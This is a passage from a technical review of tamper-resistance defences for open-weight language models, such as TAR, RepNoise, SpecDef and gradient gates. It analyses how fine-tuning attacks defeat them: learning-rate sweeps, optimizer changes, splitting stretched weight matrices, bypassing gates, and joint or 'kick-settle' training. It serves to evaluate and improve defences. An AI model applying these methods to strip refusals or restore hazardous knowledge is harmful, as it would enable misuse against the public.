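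GradDiff raises more doubt about TAR, because it is an unlearning method that involves no simulated attacks, yet it held out for about as long. Its average of 223 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 has a standard deviation of 248, which fits one run that never reached 60% and two that took about 80 steps each. The paper also reports a second sweep of GradDiff, with 126, 73, 73 and 53 steps at the four higher rates, compared with 126, 76, 66 and 66 for TAR. The delay may therefore have little to do with TAR's simulated attacks. Both methods may damage the model in ways that fine-tuning has to repair first. Testing this would take a measure of each model's general ability before the attack, which the table doesn't include.

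NPO and NPO-SAM make a cleaner comparison, since they differ mainly in the part meant to resist relearning. At four learning rates, NPO-SAM took 73, 46, 43 and 63 steps, while NPO took 66, 46, 40 and 46. Only the last gap exceeds 7 steps, and NPO's runs at that rate varied by about 25 steps between seeds. Adding SAM therefore seems to have given almost no extra resistance to relearning.

At its best settings, the attack needed about 66 steps for TAR and 23 for RMU. This threefold slowdown adds little work for an attacker, who needs only about 260 more multiple-choice questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported an average of 35.2% after attacks of 500 steps. The gap probably comes partly from the attack's texts as well as its learning rates, because TAR's simulated attackers trained on biology passages and never on multiple-choice questions.

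### Reading a curve

A single run tests only one setting, and an attack at another setting may succeed in fewer steps. The lowest step count in a sweep is likely to be a much tighter upper limit on a model's resistance than the result of any one run. For TAR, that limit is 66 steps. A developer who ran only the lowest learning rate would have reported more than 510.

The shape of the curve also helps distinguish gradient masking from genuine resistance. If a defence makes relearning harder, an attacker should need more steps at every learning rate that works. If it only stalls the optimizer at some settings, the attack should fail at those settings and run at its usual speed at others. On WMDP-Bio, TAR's curve lies above RMU's at all four of the higher rates, which suggests a small amount of genuine resistance. The flat result at the lowest rate looks more like masking, since the attack succeeds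 at a different setting within a quarter of the steps.

Averaging over the learning rates would understate the difference between the two models. If failed runs count as 510 steps, TAR averages 169 steps over the five rates and RMU averages 127, a ratio of 1.3. Comparing the fewest steps each model needed at any rate gives a ratio of 2.9. The averages mostly reflect the one rate at which neither model recovered, and the cap the testers chose.

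Every run in this table used the same warmup, clipping and batch size, so the table can't show whether TAR would have looked stronger without the warmup that Qi and colleagues found important.

### The same sweep on refusals

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also applies the five learning rates to harmful fine-tuning, which tries to remove a model's refusals. The training data are harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails. Every ten steps, a classifier judges the model's replies to 64 test questions. A run ends when the classifier marks more than 60% of the replies as harmful or when perplexity doubles. The team used the TAR and RepNoise models released by the methods' developers.

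| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 293 | 96 | 76 | 63 | 40 |
| TAR | No (58.1%) | 103 | 76 | 76 | 46 |
| RepNoise | No (9.8%) | 216 | 143 | 130 | 63 |

TAR has almost no effect here except at the lowest learning rate. At the four higher rates, the TAR model took 1.0 to 1.2 times as many steps as the undefended model. At the lowest, it counts as unbroken only because its runs ended at 58.1%, just under the 60% threshold. Similarly, TAR's developers found that it lowered compliance after fine-tuning by only about nine points.

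RepNoise did better. It took between 1.6 and 2.3 times as many steps as the undefended model, and at the lowest learning rate it barely changed in 2,597 steps. Some of the difference could come from the base models, because the released RepNoise model is a Llama-2 model and the undefended model is from the Llama-3 family. Still, a rough doubling across four learning rates looks more like small but genuine resistance than like the seed-dependent failures that Qi and colleagues exposed. It would have made little difference to an attacker, who needed 63 steps instead of 40.

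The appendix describes one pass over 6,000 examples in batches of six, which would take 1,000 steps. Some runs lasted 2,597 steps, so either the data or the batch size must have differed in those runs.

### Changing the optimizer

The curvature of the loss limits the learning rate at which training stays stable. AdamW doesn't respond to curvature directly, but some newer optimizers try to account for it. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate how sharply the loss bends for each weight and take shorter steps where it bends more. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it moves by a similar amount in every direction. If a defence works by surrounding the released weights with sharply curved loss, these optimizers should work better against it than AdamW.

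*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports that curvature-aware optimizers undid earlier defences very easily, and recommends including these optimizers in future tests. This result counts against any claim that those defences held only because the optimizer was weak, but it is limited evidence about masking. AdamW had already undone the same kinds of defence in well under 200 steps, so the success of a second optimizer doesn't reveal anything AdamW had missed.

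The team's tests on the ELM model show that a badly tuned optimizer can easily make a defence look good. ELM has no special protection, and AdamW needed only 20 steps at its best rate. With Muon at a learning rate of 0.00001, ELM scored 29% after 765 steps, and at 0.00002 it scored 43%. At 0.00005 it passed 60% after about 316 steps. A tester who swapped AdamW for Muon and kept the usual learning rate would have reported strong resistance in a model that has none. Sophia and AdaHessian were slower than AdamW on this model, taking 36 and 60 steps at their best rates. The earlier attacks on TAR that used SGD at AdamW's learning rates have the same flaw.

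Hossain and colleagues reached a similar view of AdamW. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with adapters trained on 64 harmful examples, using an automated search over training settings with 70 trials. The best trials reached about 0.63 on the StrongREJECT scale. Adding SGD and AdaFactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, to the search didn't produce a stronger attack, and the best trials still used AdamW. Increasing the data to 3,000 examples raised the score to about 0.7, so the data mattered more than the optimizer for this undefended model. This may not hold for a model trained to resist AdamW in particular, as TAR was, and the study's main tests use only AdamW.

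### Searching instead of sweeping

*TamperBench* (Hossain et al.) searches more widely than a grid of five learning rates. It uses Optuna, a program that picks each new trial based on earlier results. Across 40 trials, Optuna chooses a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001, a number of steps between 16 and 1,024, a constant or cosine schedule, a prompt format and, for adapters, a rank. The team then picks the most harmful trial whose loss on MMLU-Pro is at most one-tenth.

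Their nine attacks cover more ground than any earlier test. Two fine-tune on harmless text, with and without adapters, to imitate an ordinary developer. Two more do the same with harmful examples, and a fifth uses the harmful examples in French. Three others, called jailbreak-tuning, add fixed wording to every harmful example so that the model learns to associate that wording with compliance. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal representation of the prompt while it runs. A jailbreak-tuning attack was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning came close, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with adapters.

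Only two of the five defended models, which came from the defences' own developers, showed any benefit. CRL, which trains the model to represent harmful prompts alike so that it can't answer them in detail, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference against malicious attacks. TAR lowered the worst score over all attacks from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

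TAR's advantage comes with a large loss of ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, while the undefended model scored about 45%. The TAR model often gave the text of an answer without the letter the prompt asked for, so Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers by their content, which raised the score only to 24%. The TAR model may seem safer partly because it can no longer write detailed harmful answers, although its higher refusal rate suggests that isn't the only reason.

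The rule about preserving ability also allows TAR a smaller drop in score. A tenth of 45% is 4.5 points, but a tenth of 18% is only 1.8. With the team's 560 questions, chance alone moves a score near 18% by about 1.6 points, so a successful attack on TAR could easily fail the rule by bad luck. And because Optuna looks only for harmful settings and the team applies the rule afterwards, some of the 40 trials probably go to settings that wreck the model. Both problems would make the worst case look milder than it is. The search also didn't vary the warmup. So 0.12 is best read as an upper estimate of what TAR achieves against this kind of attack.

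Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three base models themselves, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, SDD or RSN-Tune, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B scored within 0.04 of their undefended versions. A reimplemented defence can perform worse than the original, but the team report that RSN-Tune gave no benefit with either their own code or its developers' code.

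The defences may have been built for weaker attackers. To check, the team limited the attack to 64 steps on data with only 2% harmful examples. They tuned two defences against the strongest version of this limited attack, then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model. Booster, which trains the model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning gains the attacker little, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A simplified TAR that simulates a single SGD step cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both defended models still scored 0.82 or more against the full-strength adapter attack.

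The result on the weak attack is better evidence than it may seem, because the attacker ran a new search after the defender had finished, so the defence wasn't simply tuned to one recipe. Booster appears to give Qwen3-8B genuine resistance to attacks limited to 64 steps and very little harmful data. That might be useful against accidents, or against someone who can only slip a few harmful examples into another company's fine-tuning service, but anyone with the weights can use more data.

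These results all concern refusals. Hossain and colleagues don't test whether a model regains knowledge it was trained to lose, the area where TAR's developers claimed their better results.

### Scoring the whole run

Neither the sweep nor the search looks much at what happens during an attack, which *TamperTest* tracks. Its developers point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses resists better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up with the same score. They therefore test each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and define a tamper resistance score at step t:

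TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is the average accuracy on MMLU and two other general tests. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this curve:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

where T is the length of the attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages per step. Multiplying the two scores at each moment means that a model can't earn a good result by being safe early in the attack and capable late in it, which it could if the developers took the two areas separately and multiplied them.

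The second TAR biology model ranked last of eleven, with a score of 0.145 in the main results and 0.161 in the discussion. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no tamper-resistance training, scored highest at 0.358. Over the run, TAR's safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144.

That safety figure is too high to come from guessing, which would give 0.75 on WMDP-Bio. The TAR model got only about 8% of the questions right, presumably because it failed to give a valid answer most of the time. Its capability score, which is below what guessing would give on MMLU, fits the same explanation. The damage from TAR may have been this bad before the attack, or the attack may have made it worse. Either way, the run shows that the model can't answer questions, but not whether it still has the biology knowledge. The product of safety and capability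 reflects this damage, whereas the safety score alone would make the run look like a success.

The integral can also err in the other direction, because it measures how much a model knows rather than how much it recovers. A small model that never learned much biology gets a high safety score from the first step, even if it does not resist the attack. This may help explain why Phi-3-Mini came first, and the developers suggest that its filtered, synthetic training data played a part. Dividing by the score before the attack, or plotting the change, would distinguish resistance from a lack of prior knowledge.

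*TamperTest* reports that the ranking stays stable across attack settings, and takes this as a sign that the integral captures something intrinsic to each model. It tested four sets of training texts and two batch sizes, all at a learning rate of 0.00002. Other learning rates could well have reordered the models, since a fivefold change took TAR from no visible recovery to 60% on the other team's test. Even halving the batch size moved Llama-3.1's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between Llama-3.1 and the model just above it in the defended group, a Llama-3 trained with latent adversarial training, which scored 0.321.

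## What optimization theory says: curvature, slow convergence and its reversal

The results of those sweeps depended heavily on the learning rate. The same attack on the TAR model failed at a rate of 0.000001 and succeeded at five times that rate. Optimization theory offers an explanation by relating training speed to the shape of the loss around the current weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Domenic Rosati's team, treats resistance to fine-tuning as slow convergence. A defender changes the weights once, before release, and succeeds to the extent that an attacker then needs more steps to reach a low loss on harmful data. The team use this view to build a defence called SpecDef, then prove that an informed attacker can undo it, along with a broad class of similar defences.

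### Curvature and the longest safe step

A long step is risky where the gradient changes quickly. The smoothness constant, L, limits how quickly it can change. With the loss written as f, so that L can keep its usual meaning,

‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖

for any two sets of weights θ and θ′. L is at least as large as the sharpest curvature at any point, which is the largest singular value of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, the same matrix that TAR's developers drop from their gradient.

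With a learning rate of 1/L, where L is the upper bound on the loss's curvature, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/2L. Between 1/L and 2/L the weights can overshoot and oscillate, and above 2/L they can move further from the minimum at every step. A defender who raises L therefore forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate. Many language models hardly learn at rates below about 0.000001, so the defender aims to push the highest stable rate below that.

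### Two step counts

The guaranteed decreases lead to the first bound. Over k steps they can't add up to more than the gap between the starting loss and the lowest loss, and that gap is at most (L/2)‖θ₀ − θ*‖², where θ₀ is the released model and θ* the solution. So at some point within k steps the gradient must be no larger than L‖θ₀ − θ*‖/√k. To bring it below a small number ε, it is enough to take

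k ≥ L²‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε²

steps. This holds for any smooth loss, whatever its shape. The second bound assumes a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, and an attacker who uses Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of gradient descent with momentum. To bring the loss within ε of its minimum, it is enough to take

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps. Doubling L multiplies the first count by four and the second by about 1.4. The team treat the second as the attacker's best case, because no method that uses only gradients has a better worst-case guarantee. They leave Adam out of the analysis on the grounds that its guarantees are worse and still depend on L.

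Both formulas give a sufficient number of steps, though, and an attacker may need far fewer. Nesterov's method is optimal in the sense that, for some losses with a given L, every gradient method needs about that many steps. The loss of a particular language model may not be one of them. A larger L makes slow training possible, but only experiments can show whether it happens.

### A toy example

Consider a loss with two weights:

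f(x, z) = ½·10⁴·x² + ½·z²

The minimum is at x = 0, z = 0, and L is 10⁴. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, gradient descent brings x to zero in one step. Each step multiplies z by 0.9999, so z needs about 46,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. A higher rate would shrink z faster, but above 2 × 10⁻⁴ it would make x grow in magnitude at every step. The sharp curvature along x therefore limits progress along z even after x has reached zero.

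Substituting x = u/100, which measures x in units a hundred times smaller, turns the loss into ½u² + ½z². Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 then reaches the minimum in a single step. Only the coordinates have changed, so a tester who had tried plain gradient descent in the original ones could have reported resistance of 46,000 steps in a problem that takes one step after rescaling.

A better optimizer gets part of this benefit without a change of coordinates. Well-tuned momentum needs a few hundred steps here. The factor of 10⁴ hardly slows Adam, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. But separate rescaling can't correct for a sharply curved direction that mixes many weights, so a defender has some room to slow down AdamW.

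### Three ways to slow an attacker

The team consider three defences, based respectively on where training ends, how far that is from where it starts, and how sharply curved the loss is along the way.

A defender could try to release weights from which gradient descent gets stuck in a bad minimum, a high-loss point that descent can't leave. The team expect this to fail because theoretical work on large networks suggests that such minima are rare and may not always exist, that finding one is computationally intractable, and that an attacker can escape by adding random noise to each step. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* nevertheless tries this approach, using a training objective that limits how much several steps of harmful fine-tuning can lower the loss, and reports more resistance on several pretrained models. Even a successful trap might be gradient masking, because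 a different optimizer could avoid it.

The second option is to increase the distance from the released weights to a harmful solution. Pretrained weights are close to good solutions for most tasks, which is why fine-tuning works, and the team report that methods for pushing the weights away have been ineffective. This argument applies best to a model that learned the harmful material in pretraining, because a model that never saw it may be much further away.

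Curvature is the remaining option. The team also dismiss random, high-variance gradients, which fail for the reasons Athalye and colleagues gave in 2018, and a flatter loss, which would seem to help the attacker by allowing a higher learning rate.

### How SpecDef raises the curvature

Every weight matrix can be broken down into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation. The sizes of the stretches are its singular values. The largest singular value of one weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the data and the neighbouring layers, is a proven lower bound on the network's curvature. In small three-layer networks with four units per layer, raising the largest singular value of the middle matrix from 1 to 1,000 increased the curvature from about 1.5 to 580 and the lower bound from 0.3 to 309.

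Simply stretching a matrix would ruin the model, so SpecDef adds a second matrix that cancels the stretch. If θ = UΣVᵀ is the original matrix, with the singular values in Σ, SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a number α to get Σ̃ and replaces θ with two matrices:

θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, followed by θ_comp = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ

Their product is θ, so the model gives the same outputs apart from rounding errors. The calculation takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights.

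A single weight w shows why this obstructs training. SpecDef would replace it with two factors, αw and 1/α, whose product is still w. Changing the second factor by δ changes the product by αwδ. If α is 10,000 and an optimizer moves the second factor by 0.000001, the product changes by 1% in one step. If α is a million, it changes by 100%. AdamW makes such changes from the start because its step size hardly depends on the gradient.

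The added curvature is confined to the new pair of matrices. If both stay fixed, so does their product, and the loss as a function of all the other weights is the same as before. The team overlooks this in its proof that SpecDef raises the curvature. The proof uses the part of the Hessian for the layers before and after the pair, where the two matrices are multiplied together and the inflated values cancel. The conclusion still holds because the curvature does rise when the compensating matrix itself changes, as the team measured in its small networks. But SpecDef obstructs only training runs that update the pair.

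### What SpecDef does to an attack

In the main tests, the team multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen weight matrices by a factor α. Even with α at one billion, no score on their general tests changed by more than a point. They then ran their biology relearning attack on a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with ELM. The table shows the results by α and optimizer. "Recovers" means that the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio, and "collapses" means that its perplexity on ordinary text doubled in every run.

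| Optimizer | α = 1 (unchanged) | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, five learning rates | Recovers at all five | Collapses at four, mixed at the lowest | Collapses at all five | Collapses at all five |
| Muon, three rates | Recovers at the highest | Recovers at the highest, mixed at the others | Collapses at two, mixed at the lowest | Collapses at all three |
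| AdaHessian, three rates | Recovers at all three | Collapses at two, mixed at the lowest | Collapses at all three | Not reported |
| Sophia, three rates | Recovers at two, mixed at the highest | Collapses at all three | Not reported | Not reported |

With AdamW and α at 10,000, the model usually collapsed by the first check, at step ten, and its score stayed near 20%. A large enough α also stopped Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon came closest to succeeding. At its highest learning rate and an α of 1,000, it broke the protected model in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 for the unprotected one.

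SpecDef can therefore help an attacker when α is too small. The stretch acts like a higher learning rate in a few directions, which speeds up learning until the stretch is large enough to cause a collapse. The same happened when the team fine-tuned a Llama model on harmful questions and answers. At the lowest learning rate, the unprotected model took 293 steps to pass 60% harmful replies, while the runs with α at 1,000 ended after 33 steps with an average of 67%. That average overstates the danger, because at least one of the three runs collapsed and the classifier sometimes marks garbled text as harmful. Still, the model didn't reliably collapse at every learning rate until α reached a million, compared with 2,500 in the biology test.

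GPT-OSS-20B behaved similarly when the attacker trained only LoRA adapters. Without SpecDef, the attack took 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. Setting α to 1,000 did not prevent it, while 10,000 made every run collapse within ten steps. The team also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from which other researchers had removed nudity. With an α of 100 and five deformed layers, the attacked model produced more nudity than the unprotected one. With an α of 10,000 and at least 25 layers, it produced none. In a related test on an artist's style, the strongest settings turned every image black.

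All of SpecDef's successes are collapses of this kind. A ruined model is useless to a criminal, but a collapse within ten steps shows only that the run's steps were too long for the new pair of matrices, not that the biology has become hard to relearn. The pair is stable only with tiny steps and the rest of the model needs ordinary ones, so no single learning rate suits both. The toy example had the same mismatch until the change of coordinates removed it.

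### The cost of undoing it

The team then prove in two steps that an attacker can always reverse this kind of defence. First, they argue that a defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. This assumes a network of weight matrices and activation functions, with bounded input data. It also assumes that the activation functions don't magnify differences between their inputs and that their first two derivatives are limited in the same way. The team say the result extends to common architectures, including transformers, under mild extra conditions.

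The second part gives the attacker a method and bounds the number of layers it adds. Any matrix can be written as a product of k matrices whose singular values are the kth roots of the original's. A singular value of 1,000,000 becomes three of 100, or six of 10. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)·n layers, without changing the network's outputs. The model's size therefore grows in proportion to k, but the k that the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

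To test this, the team deformed a single layer of the ELM-unlearned Llama model, fixed the learning rate at 0.00003 and added zero to three layers. The table shows how many steps the model took to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio.

| Layers added | α = 1 | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | Collapse | Collapse |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 100 | Collapse |
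| 3 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The attack worked whenever the multiplier left in each layer was about 316 or less, and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. If this pattern holds, a defender who raised α from 10⁹ to 10¹² would force the attacker to add only one more layer. The step counts are noisy, since even the undeformed model took between 30 and 80 steps, so the table is a much better guide to whether an attack worked than to how quickly.

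Undoing the defense takes more memory and computation when the defender deforms every layer, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply. The team tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose safeguard normally fails within ten training steps. SpecDef itself increased the model from 360 million to 876 million weights. Undoing it then multiplied the number of weights by about four for an α of 100,000, six for a million and ten for ten million. For the last case, however, the reported 4.99 billion weights and the increase in memory from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes both come to just under six times the defended model, so one of the ratios is probably wrong. The time for one training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If the attack still took ten steps, it would last 75 seconds instead of 27.

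This overhead also applies only during training, because the added layers are linear and the attacker can multiply them together afterwards to get back a model of the original size.

The theorem describes one way to undo the defence, but others may take less computation. The team think general methods that do so are unlikely, because scaling the stretched layers down leaves the training problem badly conditioned, and clipping the weights or storing them less precisely destroys the model. They concede, however, that an adversary can undo SpecDef itself by combining the compensating matrix with the deformed one, which restores the original matrix. The theorem therefore matters mostly for a version of the method that disguises the compensation better, instead of putting it in a separate layer next to the matrix it compensates for. The team didn't try to build one, since the theorem would apply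 to it too.

The team overstate the attack's reach when they say it works on any open-weight method that tries to maximise the time to convergence on unsafe objectives. Splitting matrices removes slowness that comes from large singular values. It can't supply knowledge that a model never had, so it wouldn't speed up an attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, except by making training faster in general.

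### Is SpecDef a form of masking?

SpecDef's gradients are accurate, and the loss rises rapidly at ordinary learning rates only because its curvature is so high. SpecDef therefore differs from thermometer encoding, the image defence whose gradient was zero almost everywhere.

Judged by the resources the best attack needs, though, SpecDef is masking. An attacker can combine the matrices with one multiplication per deformed layer and recover the model as it was before SpecDef, so R(θ) is practically equal to R(θ₀). A disguised version might fall between masking and genuine resistance, because its best known attack would need several times more memory and time per step than an attack on the control. That increase is real but small for anyone who can fine-tune a model at all.

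The team distinguish between safety and security rather than address the question of masking. By safety they mean settings without an adversary, in which a defence might stop a developer from accidentally removing a model's refusals, or stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour from a badly designed reward. By security they mean resisting people who are trying to break the defence. They claim only safety for SpecDef, and say their theorem rules out convergence-rate control as a path to security. In their view, even a defence that demanded a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money.

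The distinction is useful, but SpecDef fits the safety role less well than it first appears. As the team acknowledge, it prevents training on every subject. That includes the harmless fine-tuning during which accidental damage happens. A developer who wanted to adapt a SpecDef model would have to remove SpecDef first, and would then have no protection against such damage. The team suggest that future work tie the curvature to particular kinds of data. Until someone manages that, SpecDef suits a developer who wants nobody to adapt a model but doesn't need to stop determined people.

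### Where the earlier defences fit

Earlier defences can be classified in the same framework by how they change the curvature, and some seem to lower it. The team found signs of this when they applied SpecDef to the released RepNoise model and then fine-tuned it on harmful data. At the lowest learning rate, the model with RepNoise alone had barely changed after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added at α = 1,000, the share of harmful replies passed 60% after about 40 steps, and none of the three runs collapsed. The team suggest that RepNoise reduces curvature, which leaves the gradients too weak for small steps to have much effect, and that SpecDef restored some of it.

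If they are right, much of RepNoise's apparent strength at that rate was masking, since a change of coordinates that left the outputs alone removed it. But SpecDef also speeds up the attack on an undefended Llama model, from 293 steps to 33 (with some collapses). It is more telling that the RepNoise model and the undefended one needed almost the same number of steps after the change, although they had been far apart before it. The team conclude that defences which flatten the loss are even easier to defeat than SpecDef. They add that a subtler way of reducing curvature, based on how the singular vectors of neighbouring matrices line up, might give some resistance.

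The TAR refusal model responded differently to SpecDef. An α of 5,000 made every run collapse at all five learning rates, whereas some runs on the undefended model survived an α of 10,000. The team concludes that the two methods work well together. One explanation is that the loss already has high curvature around TAR's released weights, so a little more is enough to cause a collapse. This would fit the very large early gradients that Qi and colleagues found in a TAR biology model. But TAR also damages the model, and that damage alone may make it reach the collapse criterion sooner. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it concerns refusals, where TAR alone had clearly slowed the attack only at the lowest learning rate.

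### Blocking the gradient by design

A defender could also avoid curvature altogether and change the architecture, so that no gradient from harmful text reaches the weights. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert two fixed layers after the last transformer layer. The first, the cubic layer, takes an activation vector h and returns

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)·h

The expression in brackets is a single number, so this layer changes the vector's length but not its direction. The second layer, the inverse adapter, calculates that number from the output and divides by it to recover h. The developers build W from the null space of activations on a set of harmful examples, meaning the directions those activations do not use, so hW is close to zero for those examples. Every term in the cubic layer's gradient contains hW, so the gradient should vanish on harmful text but not on harmless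 text.

The derivation covers only the cubic layer. Together, the cubic layer and the inverse adapter return their input unchanged, so their combined derivative is 1 in every direction. Where the cubic layer's gradient is tiny, the inverse adapter's is correspondingly huge, and the two cancel. The blocking comes from a further rule that Huang and colleagues add for practical reasons. During training, the model computes ‖hW‖/‖h‖ for each example and sets the gradient to zero if this ratio is at or below a fixed threshold. This is a deliberate shattered gradient in the 2018 sense.

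The gate was tested on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of harmful questions, by fine-tuning the last five layers with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00004. Attack success rates rose from 1–7% to 21.5–78% in the undefended models, but did not change in any of the six tests with the gate.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because in two of the three sets the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the developers used to build the gate. In the third, the developers set the threshold using harmful examples that covered the attacker's data. Every harmful example therefore fell below the threshold and gave a gradient of zero, so training the five layers left the model essentially unchanged. The test shows that the gate closes on examples its developers already had. It also closes on some safe examples, and in the hardest set it let through only 79% of them for Qwen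 and 69% for Llama.

The theorem of Rosati's team doesn't cover the gate, because the gate doesn't inflate any weight matrix and an attacker has nothing to split into smaller factors. The older objection to gradient masking still applies. Athalye and colleagues' BPDA method replaces a useless gradient with an approximate one, and here the exact substitute is known, since the layers return their input. The attacker also has access to the original model's weights, so R(θ) equals R(θ₀) without the gate.

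Huang and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming a partly protected release, in which the provider keeps the gate out of the attacker's reach by freezing it, encrypting it or entangling it with other computation. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace the gate, arguing that such attacks require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't measure the difference. They propose merging the inverse adapter with a neighbouring transformer layer, which they call a preliminary feasibility check. Encryption or special hardware might protect a model well if it kept the gate in place, but the protection would come from the encryption or hardware itself. Rosati's team also point to hardware attestation and encryption as possible routes to security, for much the same reason.

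The gate can fail even if nobody alters it, because it depends on where the model places harmful text in its activations, and further training moves that. Huang and colleagues continued to train the protected Qwen model on harmless data unlike the data used for calibration. The gate still blocked every harmful example at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00004, but at the higher rate the share of safe examples it let through fell to 59%. At 0.0003 it blocked none of the harmful examples. They don't report whether harmful fine-tuning then succeeds, though with the gate open there is little left to prevent it. An attacker under their threat model may choose both the data and the learning rate, but their main test of resistance used only one rate, 0.00004.

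## Attacks designed around the defence, and attacks without training

Changing the seed, warmup or learning rate still tests a defence only against ordinary fine-tuning. An adaptive attack, like those that broke the image defences in 2018, targets the defence itself. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and tried to design attacks that exploit what these defences have in common. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, uses two adaptive attacks. A later version replaces them with longer runs of ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that the defences obstruct the way to harmful behaviour near the released weights but leave the behaviour in the model.

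### Anchoring and self-destruction

An attacker who wants a useful model has to make it comply with harmful requests and keep it capable. Zloczower and colleagues sort the defences by which of these goals they try to block. Anchoring defences try to keep the loss on harmful answers high while the attacker trains to lower it. Twelve of the fifteen defences do this, including TAR, MLAC, RepNoise and Booster. Self-destruction defences let the attacker lower that loss, but train the model beforehand so that lowering it ruins the model's general ability.

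They also group the methods by what each prepares the model for. The last column below follows from their argument about where each kind of protection should fail.

| What training prepares for | Methods | Where protection should end |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, NPO-SAM, LoX, AntiDote | When the changes grow larger |
| Harmful text as the model represents it at release | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA | When training rebuilds the representations |
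| A short simulated attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA | When the attack is longer or different |
| A link between harmful progress and lost ability | SEAM, SDD | When training breaks the link |

The boundaries between the categories are loose. The first version of the paper lists AntiDote with the simulated attacks, for example, and the later one moves it. TAR is also harder to place than the table suggests. Its developers intended it to anchor the model, but it also partly destroys the model when someone attacks it, because an attack that TAR withstands still leaves general ability low. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore warn ordinary users to keep hazardous texts out of their fine-tuning data.

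### Two adaptive attacks

One of the attacks trains on harmful and harmless examples together, so that the attacker minimises

L_attack = L_h + L_c

where L_h is the loss on harmful answers and L_c the loss on ordinary instructions. The harmless examples don't teach the model to refuse or to comply, and serve only to preserve its ability, a job that TAR's developers had left to the attacker.

A link between harmful progress and lost ability may not hold against this attack. Suppose a defence has trained the gradients of the two losses to point in nearly opposite directions. Scale both gradients to length 1 and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. A small step along the negative of their sum lowers each loss at a rate proportional to 1 + c. If the gradients are exactly opposed, c is −1 and neither loss falls. If c is −0.9, both fall a tenth as fast as either would if minimised alone.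 The defence has then slowed the attacker tenfold at the released weights, but this advantage lasts only while the gradients stay opposed.

The benefit is less certain against an anchoring defence. If the gradient from harmful text is weak or misleading near the released weights, the gradient from harmless text still moves the model, and may move it to weights where the harmful gradient is useful again.

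The other attack, which Zloczower and colleagues call kick-settle, trains only on harmful examples. It begins with a brief period of very large steps, meant to move the weights out of the region the defence controls, and then continues as ordinary fine-tuning.

This attack might work badly on TAR, because Qi and colleagues got past TAR's obstacle with a gentler start, and a harsher one could damage the model more. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it shows why an attack that suits one defence may be a poor test of another.

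### The evidence from these attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested Booster, CTRAP, VAA, Vaccine and SDD on three chat models, Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also attacked a public Zephyr-7B model from which other researchers had removed biology knowledge with NPO-SAM. Neither version of their paper attacks TAR or MLAC, so its conclusions apply to TAR only because of how TAR is classified.

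The clearest sign of masking comes from Vaccine, which trains a model to keep refusing while its activations are disturbed. On a Qwen3-8B model defended this way, an attack that trained only on harmful examples reached a harmful loss of 1.93 after five passes through the data, barely below the 1.96 it reached after one. The joint attack reached 1.74, even though lowering the harmful loss was only part of its objective, so weights with a lower harmful loss existed and the simpler attack had missed them.

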